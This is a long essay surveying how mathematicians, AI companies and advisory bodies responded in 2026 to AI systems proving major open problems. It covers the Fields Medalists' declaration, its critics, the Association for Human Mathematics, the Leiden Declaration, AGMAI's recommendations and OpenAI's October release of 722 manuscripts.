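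Formal verification does not fill this gap. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-authored, points out that people must also judge whether a formally checked result is new and whether it matters. But once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one, other mathematicians can safely use the theorem without following its proof, which is enough for many purposes.

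There is also a precedent for correct theorems harming a field. Understanding AI retells a story from William Thurston, who early in his career quickly proved a string of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He explained the ideas behind them much less well, and other mathematicians left until the subfield died. He concluded that people had wanted personal understanding, not just answers. The story supports the signatories, but it also shows that one mathematician can do this kind of damage without AI.

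Nguyen goes further and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since people already live among natural phenomena they don't understand. Nguyen also argues that anyone who thinks mathematical truths exist independently of us should welcome a machine that finds more of them. A natural reply is Cohn's argument that people who lack understanding cannot work out what to ask. In October Tao made the related argument that mathematical understanding helps to advance and align the real-world uses of mathematics. For example, an engineer can use a theorem she cannot prove, but somebody needs to know whether its assumptions hold for the bridge she is designing.

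Nguyen's last example is longitude. Working out a ship's east–west position was once a major scientific challenge that attracted enormous effort and large rewards. Satellite navigation now does it for people with no expertise, and nobody mourns the old skill. If celebrated problems also turn out to be easy for machines, he would count that as a discovery, not a loss. "Easy" fairly describes the cycle double cover conjecture, which a public model proved in an hour, but it is an exaggeration for Navier–Stokes.

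The comparison works for people who want only the answer, such as a captain who uses satellite navigation to find the ship's position. It works less well for activities whose main benefits come along the way. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, offers a better comparison for these. As a student, he would go to the library for one book and notice a more interesting one beside it. Readers who search online find the book faster but don't see the books shelved around it. Gans points out that hardly anyone looks for things this way now, although people once treasured it. The signatories would say that mathematics has more to lose, because mathematicians found many of their best ideas while looking for something else.

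### Needles and haystacks

Klainerman's short note is about the Navier–Stokes result and does not discuss the declaration, but it addresses the same fear. Young mathematicians had told him they wondered whether anyone would still need them. On the present evidence, he answers, "a categorical yes". He thinks AI systems have shown they can find a needle "once someone else has built the haystack and pointed to it". People still choose which haystacks to build, by deciding which questions matter and what a real answer would look like, and he calls this the more interesting half of the work.

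Klainerman illustrates this with fluids. When the Clay Institute posed its problem, most experts believed that a fluid left to itself would always flow smoothly. Klainerman thinks this is almost certainly wrong, but he also thinks the breakdowns are too unstable for any experiment or computation to detect. He therefore proposes a different conjecture, that without an outside force every smooth starting state leads to smooth flow for all time, except for those in some exceptional set. Mathematicians would first have to define "exceptional" precisely, and getting the question right in this way would be a substantial part of the achievement.

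Some signatories had expected a similar division of labour. According to Understanding AI, Yu Deng predicted at a press conference in July that mathematicians would develop new theories and frameworks while AI handled some of the technical details. He signed the declaration less than two months later, so he evidently thought he could be hopeful about AI and still object to how companies use it.

Klainerman's description of AI's most striking results as particular examples was soon out of date. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge announced he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis says that infinitely many points, the nontrivial zeros of a certain function, all lie on one line, so no example could prove it, though a single counterexample could have disproved it. By 4 December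 Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, was writing about proofs of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a whole family of functions.

These proofs refute the description but not the haystack argument, because people had posed both problems long before. There is better evidence against that argument. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) says that the systems he works with already produce "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than calculate. In August Daniel Litt pointed out that a user could ask Codex, an OpenAI tool, to pick conjectures as well as resolve them, though picking a conjecture is much easier than posing one that other people will want to spend years on.

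Tsimerman doubts that even the harder task of building theories will remain exclusive to people. When Understanding AI asked him whether AI would fail at it, he replied that people had once said a machine that could speak would never do mathematics, and later that one that could win contests would never do research. His argument is only an extrapolation, but predictions against it have fared badly over the past year.

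Braverman argues for a human role in mathematics that would remain however capable machines become. He dislikes the question of what will happen to mathematics because it treats mathematicians as spectators, and would rather ask what they want to happen. A family can decide what to cook even if a chef would choose better, and mathematicians could likewise go on deciding which mathematics interests them after machines learn to pose good questions. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, adds that even solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of connected conjectures in and around number theory, would not "solve" number theory. He compares the idea to thinking that the periodic table solved chemistry.

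Neither Klainerman's argument nor Braverman's removes the signatories' concern about students, because people have to learn which questions are worth asking. Many of the problems that shaped Tsimerman in graduate school came from Sarnak, and he only later set out to prove that he could choose his own. Klainerman doesn't say how beginners would develop that judgement if AI systems solved their practice problems.

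### The companies or the technology

*A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), published two days after the declaration, assumes that AI systems will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics. Litt sees no consensus about what mathematicians are trying to do. Some want to solve problems, some treat mathematics as play or poetry, and some want to pass on a love of the subject. His own goals are to produce and understand high-quality mathematics and to produce high-quality mathematicians.

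Litt argues that, in practice, the profession has turned such goals into proving theorems. To show how badly this can go, he imagines a computer that starts from the axioms of set theory and applies the rules of deduction for ever. It would prove theorem after theorem, nearly all of them worthless. He then imagines a much smarter machine that asks fundamental questions, answers them and writes beautiful explanations. People would still have to study those explanations to understand them, so he expects more need for human mathematicians than ever.

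In an earlier post he had compared this future to a library that holds a proof of every theorem and has excellent guides. He thought mathematicians there would be thrilled and would immediately start asking about their favorite conjectures. The comparison is attractive and addresses the fear that nothing would remain to be done, but such a library suits people who already know what to ask and enjoy reading the answers. It might not appeal to Tsimerman, who wants to find the answers first.

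Litt shares the signatories' fear that human understanding could stall. *The End of Mathematics* (2026), a talk he gave in August at a summit at OpenAI, describes how this could happen, though he does not consider the scenario a prediction. In it, universities go on rewarding people for papers and theorems, so the best career strategy is "playing the slot machine for conjectures", which means asking a model to settle a conjecture, publishing whatever comes out and trying again. Hardly anyone reads the results, including the people who publish them.

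He had already seen some signs of this. The number of new combinatorics papers each week had risen sharply. On MathOverflow, a question-and-answer website for research mathematicians, questions and answers had declined, and he thinks AI probably explains much of the fall since early 2025. Three groups had produced very similar proofs of the same conjecture almost simultaneously. Several colleagues had told him that they would no longer discuss unfinished work, because a model could nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. That is testimony from a few people, but it dates from a month before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so the secrecy that Tao warned about in September had already begun.

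Litt disagrees with the signatories about the cause of the problem, which he thinks is the technology. "The basic issue is not the labs' behavior, ethical or not," he writes. He warns against plans that depend on the companies losing interest in mathematics or on a financial bubble bursting. Existing models can produce fairly good results for a few dollars, so he considers it absurd to expect anything like the present arrangements to survive. He also advises against retreating to work that AI still does badly, such as building theories or explaining proofs, because the models improve faster than universities adapt.

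The events of 2026 partly support Litt. If every company stopped using open problems as benchmarks tomorrow, its customers could keep working on them with the public models. But no customer would have paid for the Navier–Stokes effort, and OpenAI alone decided to undertake it and to publish the proof within days. The companies' choices affect which problems are solved first and how much anyone learns from the solutions. Litt is probably right about the long run, but the signatories had good reason to complain about the events of that week.

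Calegari reaches a similar practical conclusion but is angrier at the companies. He calls the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October "atrociously written". He still thinks mathematicians should put their effort into how they hire, publish and train students, because they have much more control over these things than over trillion-dollar companies.

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he too fears for his job, but says that many recent statements confuse such fears with the aim of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working". He deliberately names nobody. The signatories never ask anyone to leave a problem unsolved, so his criticism does not fit the declaration. It comes closer to fitting Tao's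 posts about Navier–Stokes.

### Where the critics and the signatories part

Gowers and Tsimerman disagree with the signatories about values. They deny that understanding has to come first, and no experiment could show which side is right. The signatories could answer most of this objection by deleting the word "only".

Nguyen and the signatories both value understanding, but they disagree about what will happen. He thinks mathematicians can build safely on theorems nobody has understood and will interpret the ones that matter. The signatories expect that explanations will stop being passed on if too few people volunteer to explain. How mathematicians treat the new proofs over the next few years should show who is closer to the truth.

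Klainerman thinks people will still choose which questions to work on. The signatories could agree, but they doubt that people can learn to choose well without practice solving problems. Klainerman disagrees more sharply with Tsimerman and Litt, who expect machines to become good at choosing questions too.

Litt and the signatories differ most over what to do. If the companies' goals are the problem, mathematicians should press the companies to change them. But if the problem is that proofs have become easy to produce, mathematicians have to change what they reward, whatever the companies do.

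## Critics who think the declaration asks for too little

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, wanted the signatories to call for a change in what mathematicians reward. He agrees with them that mathematics is about understanding. But in a reply that Proofs and Prompts published on 18 September, he says the declaration left him "completely dissatisfied", mostly because of what it leaves out.

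### Rewards that are older than AI

Doğan responds "Well, of course" to the claim that companies and mathematicians have different goals. He argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are businesses, and nobody had reason to expect them to follow mathematicians' norms. He thinks the complaint makes the profession look naive, especially as Tao had spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI.

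That is fair if the declaration was meant only for mathematicians, but the signatories wanted other readers too. Tao links to a French version that Le Monde published the same day. A newspaper reader who sees a company announce a famous proof could easily assume that mathematicians had wanted exactly that.

Doğan is more persuasive about rewards. Long before AI, universities judged postdocs by their publication lists, departments counted papers and citations, and journals competed for results. He finds it strange that mathematicians rewarded output for decades and now complain when machines turn out to be very good at it. Twenty-five Fields Medalists acting together could have pushed universities to change, and he thinks they wasted the chance.

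Bessis writes that mathematicians complain in private about the obsession with proving things first, but that an honour code keeps them quiet in public and only a Fields Medal frees them to say what they like. This makes the omission look worse, since the declaration comes from Fields Medalists. Only three weeks before the declaration, Tao had proposed giving less prestige to first proofs, but it says merely that the profession "will need to adapt".

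Lior Pachter, who worked in Berkeley's mathematics department for 18 years, is harsher in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026). He accepts that the companies do not aim at understanding, but says that mathematicians do not either. He contrasts the signatories' statement that they nurture students and ideas "with great care" with the treatment of people who worked on fluids and related equations. Juliusz Schauder taught in a high school because antisemitism kept him out of university posts, and many mathematicians abroad declined to help him before the Germans murdered him. Olga Ladyzhenskaya settled the two-dimensional version of the Navier–Stokes problem in 1958, and the Fields committee shortlisted her that year but did not give her a medal. When Karen Uhlenbeck looked for a permanent job after her 1968 doctorate, she heard that "people did not hire women".

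Pachter picked cases that suit his argument, and most are more than 50 years old. They show that the signatories flatter their profession, but they aren't evidence that AI will leave students no worse off.

Two weeks before the declaration, Guo (2026) proposed in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that authors get no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. They would get credit for what remained, such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the mathematics. This would prevent people from building careers on proofs generated in an afternoon. But a student who spent a month on a lemma that a chatbot could prove would also get no credit for it, and the signatories want students to do that kind of work.

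The credit would also shrink with every new model. Doğan himself asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stop there. If it learns to choose problems and create concepts too, Guo's subtraction will leave very little credit. Proposals like this are at an early stage. According to the introduction to Braverman's essay, three theoretical computer scientists were still surveying colleagues in December on how FOCS, one of their field's two leading conferences, should change.

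### The case for refusing AI

Reforms like these would leave mathematicians free to use AI. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) argues for "total opposition" to it. Weinreich wrote the first draft in late July, soon after researchers reported that an AI system called Danus had produced its own version of a paper that a mathematician had not yet released.

Weinreich thinks mathematicians care less about solutions than about solving problems. He points out that they invite one another to speak on whatever they proved last, important or not, and that graduate students largely choose their own topics. A problem's importance often discourages people from competing over it. He compares mathematicians to athletes, whose job is "not quite to win, but rather to play their sport well". He is closer to Gowers than to the signatories in valuing problem-solving for its own sake.

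On this view, a published paper certifies that its author practised mathematics and came to understand one piece of it completely, but an AI-generated paper does not. Weinreich also thinks people gain much of their understanding by writing. He asks his readers whether they best understand the mathematics they have refereed, sketched on a napkin, or written up themselves.

Weinreich therefore rejects Tao's plan to give more prestige to people who verify and digest proofs. Checking large numbers of AI papers sounds boring to him, and he expects AI companies to offer to automate that too. Tao disclosed that his own explanation of the Jacobian counterexample was a report of AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws, but is only relaying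 the grandmasters' moves.

Most mathematicians would probably answer his question about writing as he expects. But people who write up a proof have usually spent months finding it, so their answer doesn't show whether they learned more from finding the proof or from writing it up. If they learned more from the writing, a mathematician could let a model find the proof and then write it up herself. The chess comparison also assumes that the messenger learns nothing, but someone who works through a machine's explanation may learn a good deal.

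Weinreich also worries about jobs, and asks why universities that can generate papers at will would pay professors. This worry fits awkwardly with his claim that practice is the point, because a government that funds mathematics for its results has no obvious reason to pay people to reach them more slowly.

He more specifically criticizes the funding of First Proof, the test in which experts refereed AI solutions to ten research problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded this test of their own products, and some of the money went to research grants for the referees. The directors took no pay. This funding doesn't show that the referees were lenient, but it is a conflict of interest in one of the few controlled tests available.

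Weinreich wants every mathematics department to set up a committee on AI. Departments would restrict AI in student work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid it, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. Funders would offer grants and prizes for what he calls natural mathematics, and journals would recognise co-ownership of a paper by anyone who fully understands it.

He doesn't explain how a department would check that a paper was AI-free. A promotion committee cannot see whether a candidate asked a chatbot for help at home. Extra credit for AI-free papers would therefore also reward people who hide their use of AI, which is what Tao most wants to prevent.

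### The Association for Human Mathematics

Weinreich ended his essay by calling on like-minded mathematicians to find one another, and about 150 of them emailed him within six weeks. On 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 100 mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics. Others had been calling for resistance too. Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, wrote in *Mathematicians need to act* that one of OpenAI's August results "ruined my morning". Chu also wanted a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems, according to Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*.

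The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) said in its launch announcement that its main goal was to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". It set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies. Anyone in mathematical research, from graduate students upwards, can join for free.

According to the Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* page, every member publicly commits not to give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts. Members can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members do not use AI models in research at all.

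The general rules are less strict than Weinreich's essay. An ordinary member may ask a model for a proof as long as she writes the paper herself, which follows his argument about writing but not the one about practice. Most members go further, though. On 8 October, 532 of the 808 members belonged to the caucus.

The association had about 700 members in late September. The French news site Actu Alt Plus counted 1,008 members on 21 October, 654 of them in the caucus (*Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI*, 2026). Membership grew by about a quarter in the two weeks after OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics on 6 October.

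On 7 October, the Association for Human Mathematics called that release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (*Statements*, 2026). It complained that the company had ignored the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies. AGMAI had said that companies should not test advanced problems on models they have not released.

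The boycott has had little or no visible effect. As Actu Alt Plus points out, membership does not bind any journal or university, and in late October the working groups had not yet delivered their proposals.

### Whether refusal only moves the work elsewhere

If some mathematicians refuse to work with AI companies, others may take their place. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with its own staff and thousands of agents, so a boycott by outsiders would probably not have delayed the solution. Refusal could matter more where companies need outside experts for work such as refereeing a test, writing training material or appearing in a promotional video. The companies can hire replacements, but few would give them as much credibility as Tao did.

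Refusing to use AI raises a different difficulty. A mathematician who refuses may lose a job to one who publishes twice as much with it, while the number of AI-generated papers barely changes. Weinreich replies that mathematicians run their own profession and can change its incentives. He also hopes, more modestly, that human mathematicians will at least "persist as a minority". The objection has little force against this hope, because a department whose members can still find and write proofs unaided preserves the skill whatever other departments do.

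In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but forbid it to prove the main theorem. He uses language models to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to look for mistakes, then reads it critically himself. He is also extremely worried about the environmental, economic and political effects of AI.

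His objection counts against rules that allow AI only for small steps. It doesn't affect the AI-free caucus, which rules out both uses, or the association's general rule, which concerns writing.

Juhász's warning against protecting "a familiar way of working" applies much more to Weinreich than to the signatories. Proofs and Prompts summarises Juhász's aim as enlarging public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. Weinreich doubts that people can gain that understanding without doing the work. They disagree about whether a mathematician who closely studies a machine's proof understands it as well as one who found and wrote it herself, which could be tested.

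### The Leiden Declaration

Anyone who wanted detailed rules could already find some in the 11-page *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), released on 2 June. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists had met at Leiden University in September 2025 to discuss how machines were changing mathematical research, and sixteen of them then drafted the Leiden text. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that he doubted he had ever seen so much debate over such a short text.

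The International Mathematical Union, Tao and Scholze endorsed the declaration, according to *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026). Jim Portegies, who convened the working group, presented it at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, according to Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*

The Leiden group names five values and says that AI threatens each of them:

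1. A proof makes a result certain and explains why it is true. AI systems can produce convincing proofs that are wrong, and referees are struggling to keep up.
2. Named people take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Models often fail to cite the work they draw on.
3. Anyone with enough expertise can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Many researchers lack access to the new tools or object to the companies that own them, and they may lose out if employers and funders start to reward AI use for its own sake.
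4. Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before specialists can assess them.
5. Mathematicians develop judgement and decide for themselves what to study. Companies may draw them towards questions that suit machines.

Of the 23 recommendations, 11 are for individual mathematicians. Tao quotes four of these in his essay, and another is to consider whether protecting these values is worth a slower result. Eight are for mathematical organisations and funders, which should insist on peer-reviewed publication, oppose training on authors' work without consent, and support laboratories financially independent of industry. Such a laboratory could run a test like First Proof without the companies' money. The other four are for policymakers, who should strengthen authors' legal rights, consult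 experts instead of relying on press releases, regulate the AI industry, and pay for public computing.

None of the 23 recommendations is addressed to AI companies. The group observes that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. It asks only that joint projects meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and that employees remain free to speak openly about company policy.

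| Subject | Leiden Declaration, June 2026 | The declaration, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Warns of convincing but wrong proofs | Accepts that AI solves major problems |
| Problems as benchmarks | Objects that they mislead people about a product's general reasoning | Objects that the practice harms mathematics |
| Announcements | Organisations should insist on peer review | Criticises haste but proposes no rule |
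| Earlier work | Authors should look for sources and admit gaps | Raises "attribution and plagiarism questions" |
| Rewards | Warns that AI use may distort hiring and funding | Does not mention hiring, funding or prizes |
| Students | Says the threats often hit them hardest, but has no recommendation on training | Explains why they need problems, but has no recommendation on training |
| Companies | Joint projects should meet academic standards | Says their decisions matter greatly, but makes no specific request |
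| Governments | Makes four recommendations | Calls on society to address the issues |

The Leiden group had objected to the use of problems as benchmarks three months before the signatories did. The group's text describes the technology as of May 2026, and its warnings about unreliable proofs and exaggerated capabilities seemed less pressing by September, when a computer had checked every step of the Navier–Stokes proof.

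The signatories say more than the Leiden group about training and about how ideas pass from one mathematician to another. The Leiden group barely discusses training because it writes about research. On the second subject, the Leiden Declaration comes closest to a rule when it suggests that organisations might require human descriptions of a machine proof's central arguments. Endorsing the Leiden rules would have made the signatories' declaration more concrete but would not have resolved what worried them most.

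Some critics dislike the Leiden rules themselves. Weinreich thinks they leave signatories too much room for interpretation. Bachman, by contrast, worries in *The Leiden Declaration* that the concern about attribution may put individual credit ahead of progress in mathematics.

### What a short text could gain

The signatories gave up wide consultation for speed, and their declaration gathered names faster than the Leiden Declaration did. By Doğan's count, more than 7,200 people had signed it within five days, whereas the Leiden Declaration had about 2,100 signatures after nine days and 4,445 by 24 November. The Association for Human Mathematics, which asks people to change how they work, had about 1,000 members after six weeks.

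The pattern suggests that people sign more readily when a text asks less of them. But the September declaration also had 25 famous names and a week of headlines about Navier–Stokes behind it, and no one can tell how many signatures came from its brevity. The numbers are also a poor measure of commitment, since the declaration's signatories promised nothing.

More rules would probably not have restrained the companies. The Leiden Declaration was two months old and had the International Mathematical Union's support when OpenAI published its August results without properly citing recent work. Mathematicians have more influence over universities and journals, because they sit on hiring committees and editorial boards. The declaration could easily have asked hiring committees, in a single sentence, to stop counting papers, though perhaps not all 25 medalists would then have signed it.

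## How mathematicians, AI companies and public bodies have answered the call

The signatories wrote that mathematicians, AI companies and society more broadly must act. OpenAI reacted within ten days. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says the company responded to the declaration by approaching mathematicians, which led to AGMAI, the group of mathematicians that advises AI companies. Hairer signed the declaration and is a member of the group.

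On 21 September, OpenAI introduced its advisory group in a statement titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It also reported that, besides Navier–Stokes, an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. The company had started training the model on 28 August, four days before it set agents to work on the Millennium problems. OpenAI said the pace had surprised its own mathematicians.

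OpenAI gave no details of these solutions at the time. For the next two weeks, someone working on a well-known problem could hardly tell whether a machine had already solved it.

OpenAI also said the group would not advise on "how to pace our internal progress on mathematics", NPR reported. The signatories had complained that companies race to solve famous problems and publish the solutions too hastily. OpenAI asked for help with publishing but did not offer mathematicians any say over how fast it pursues solutions.

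### Nine unpaid advisers

OpenAI first wanted an advisory board. The mathematicians it approached declined and, with the company's agreement, formed an independent group and invited others to join. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, a member of the group, explained in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that the mathematicians did not want "any special relationship with OpenAI" and wanted to be free to give the same advice to any company.

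The other eight members are François Charles (École normale supérieure in Paris), Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten (both at the Institute for Advanced Study), Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford) and Ravi Vakil (Stanford). Hairer signed the declaration and Gowers declined to, so the group includes more than one side of that argument. All nine are senior mathematicians, although much of the declaration is about students.

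The Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, hosts AGMAI and helps with computing, legal questions and communications. The members are unpaid and publish their recommendations. The group states that it has no power to make decisions at any company. Hairer says the members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

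Hairer says he joined partly because he thinks companies have been releasing important results with "abject levels of scholarship", and mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain afterwards. He also argues that AI has already changed mathematical research, and that ignoring the companies on principle would mean refusing to acknowledge this. In his view, declining would also have made it easy for OpenAI to portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. And he had just signed a declaration calling on the companies to act, so he would have felt like a hypocrite if he had backed out when one of them contacted him.

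The last reason is persuasive for him personally. The first is weaker, because mathematicians had already explained how to do better. The Leiden Declaration was more than three months old, and OpenAI could have learned that authors should cite earlier work without nine new advisers. The mathematician Jerome Buzzi made a similar objection in a comment on Hairer's post. He wrote that if the companies had been at all interested in academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help them meet those standards. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and work out what the new tools mean for them.

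Hairer concedes much of the case against the group. He accepts that nine people are not a representative sample of a profession with strong and varied opinions, and that the companies can ignore the group's advice. He also thinks it would be naive to believe that they won't try to spin it. The members had tried to avoid becoming OpenAI's panel, but the day after the launch NPR described Hairer as a member of "OpenAI's independent panel".

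### What AGMAI asked for

AGMAI put a feedback form online and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September, eight days after AGMAI launched, it published its advice as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The members write that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality is the largest group but may not be a majority, and the respondents were self-selected. AGMAI still consulted much more widely than the signatories did in September.

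The members begin by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI had said the group would not advise on pace, so the members went beyond the questions the company wanted answered. Peter Woit of Columbia University, who welcomed the recommendations in *A Modest Proposal*, called the request "a strong demand".

The rest of the document is for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a new proof and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI sees no need for special rules. The mathematician should post the paper, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. The new rules concern proofs that nobody understands yet, not even the people who prompted the model.

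For those, AGMAI asks companies to publish as soon as possible. Although the declaration complained of haste, this request makes sense after OpenAI's announcement of 21 September, because a company that announces solutions without showing them leaves other people working on problems that may no longer be open. AGMAI also wants the company to prepare the papers properly, by searching the literature for related ideas and getting a model to rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper, with a friendly introduction. If a model independently produces an idea that someone has already published, the paper should cite that person.

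These two requests conflict when there are hundreds of proofs. AGMAI partly resolves this by accepting that current models may not reach human standards of citation and explanation. It asks companies to do what they can before release and then pay for the remaining work.

AGMAI's request for money is its most important addition to the declaration. The signatories had warned that ideas from AI would never quite come to life without willing mathematicians, but they did not say who should support those mathematicians. AGMAI says the company whose model produced the results should pay, with the amount depending on their importance and complexity. Existing nonprofit organisations would distribute the money, so that neither the companies nor AGMAI chooses the projects. Otherwise a company could direct attention to whichever results made its model look best.

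### The release of 6 October

One week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same internal model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

The model had tried about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but note that it is well below the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two sets of problems may not have been equally hard. Even so, the comparison shows why AGMAI wanted companies to disclose their failures, since a reader who saw only the 372 successes could easily overestimate the model.

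According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which customers can buy. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. By that estimate, the successful work on all 372 problems cost less than $400,000, whereas NPR puts the cost of the September search for solutions to the Millennium problems at $15 million to $20 million.

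OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. The table compares the main recommendations with the release.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Continued, and called it important to do so | No |
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future releases | Partly |
| Write each proof up as a readable paper | Promised clearer papers in future releases | Partly |
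| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own pages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, while looking for alternatives | No |
| Make papers citable and record every change | Gave citation details for each paper and kept earlier versions public | Mostly |
| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average for computing | Mostly not |
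| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of the manuscripts | Partly |
| Say how the company chose the problems and how many the model failed to solve | Reported about 4,000 attempts | Partly |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, and let independent bodies choose the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Promised |

OpenAI mostly followed the advice that took little effort. It could count the attempts and keep old versions online without changing its plans. It could also easily have published every prompt, especially if nearly every paper came from a single one, and it is hard to see why it published only ten. Other people could have used the prompts to judge how much help the model had received.

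There has been some progress since August. When OpenAI released its ten earlier results, it wrote that it hoped mathematicians would engage with them and bring the ideas to life. In October it offered to pay for some of that work, but it gave no amount or date and did not say whether an independent organisation would choose the projects.

OpenAI weakened its promise about correctness, though. It had formalised all ten August proofs in Lean and taken responsibility for their correctness. In October, Constantin reports, it warned that some results without a formal version could have problems, which it said it would fix quickly. Mathematicians also correct papers after posting them, but they don't normally post hundreds at once and wait for readers to find the mistakes.

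### The case for testing unreleased models

OpenAI rejected AGMAI's first request, explaining that it wanted to give scientists the model that produced these results and was working to release it responsibly. In the meantime, it said, it needed to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields.

A company has to test a model before selling it, but it can do so without open problems. First Proof had measured research ability with questions that mathematicians had already solved, so it used up no problems the field was still working on. Such questions are scarce, and experts have to write them and referee the answers, so OpenAI could not have assembled 4,000 of them at short notice. But fewer would have been enough to show that its model was good at mathematics.

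AGMAI's own objection is about access. It fears a "two-tier system" in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else because only they can use the best models. The October results strengthen this objection because they cost only a few hundred dollars a problem. Many mathematicians could have afforded that, and with access to the models they could have decided which problems to give to a machine and which to keep for themselves or their students.

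Waiting for the public release would have let thousands of people who know the field make the choices, rather than one company, though the problems would not have stayed open for long.

AGMAI also asked companies not to use mathematical results to market their models. OpenAI's October announcement is short and fairly restrained, with none of the celebration that accompanied Navier–Stokes. But publishing 722 manuscripts almost inevitably advertises the model that wrote them, even if the announcement is modest.

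### Errors in the first few days

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them. The other two relied on a construction from that manuscript, so they failed too.

By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted repairs to 14 more manuscripts, which they consider normal for research at this level. Within four days, readers had found problems in a total of 17 manuscripts, about 2% of the release. This share is not an estimate of the error rate, because experts had barely started reading.

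Errors in one paper can spread because the manuscripts build on one another. One of the most important results concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The model's 62-page paper on fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed those when Leech and colleagues wrote, so an expert would have had to check all three papers to be sure of the result.

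Formal verification can stop this kind of spread. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. For those, people only had to compare the formal statements with the original problems. For the other 419, they had to check the arguments themselves. At a plausible two weeks each, this would take one expert about 16 years of full-time work. OpenAI said it would add more formal proofs, which would reduce the checking but not the work of understanding the arguments.

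### How mathematicians judged the release

More than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions, which Signal Desk summarised. They used words such as "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented", which express amazement as much as disapproval, and expected the field to need years to make sense of the results. Leech and colleagues wondered whether 6 October was the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. They noted that the release included 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list, although AI systems had drawn up the ranking.

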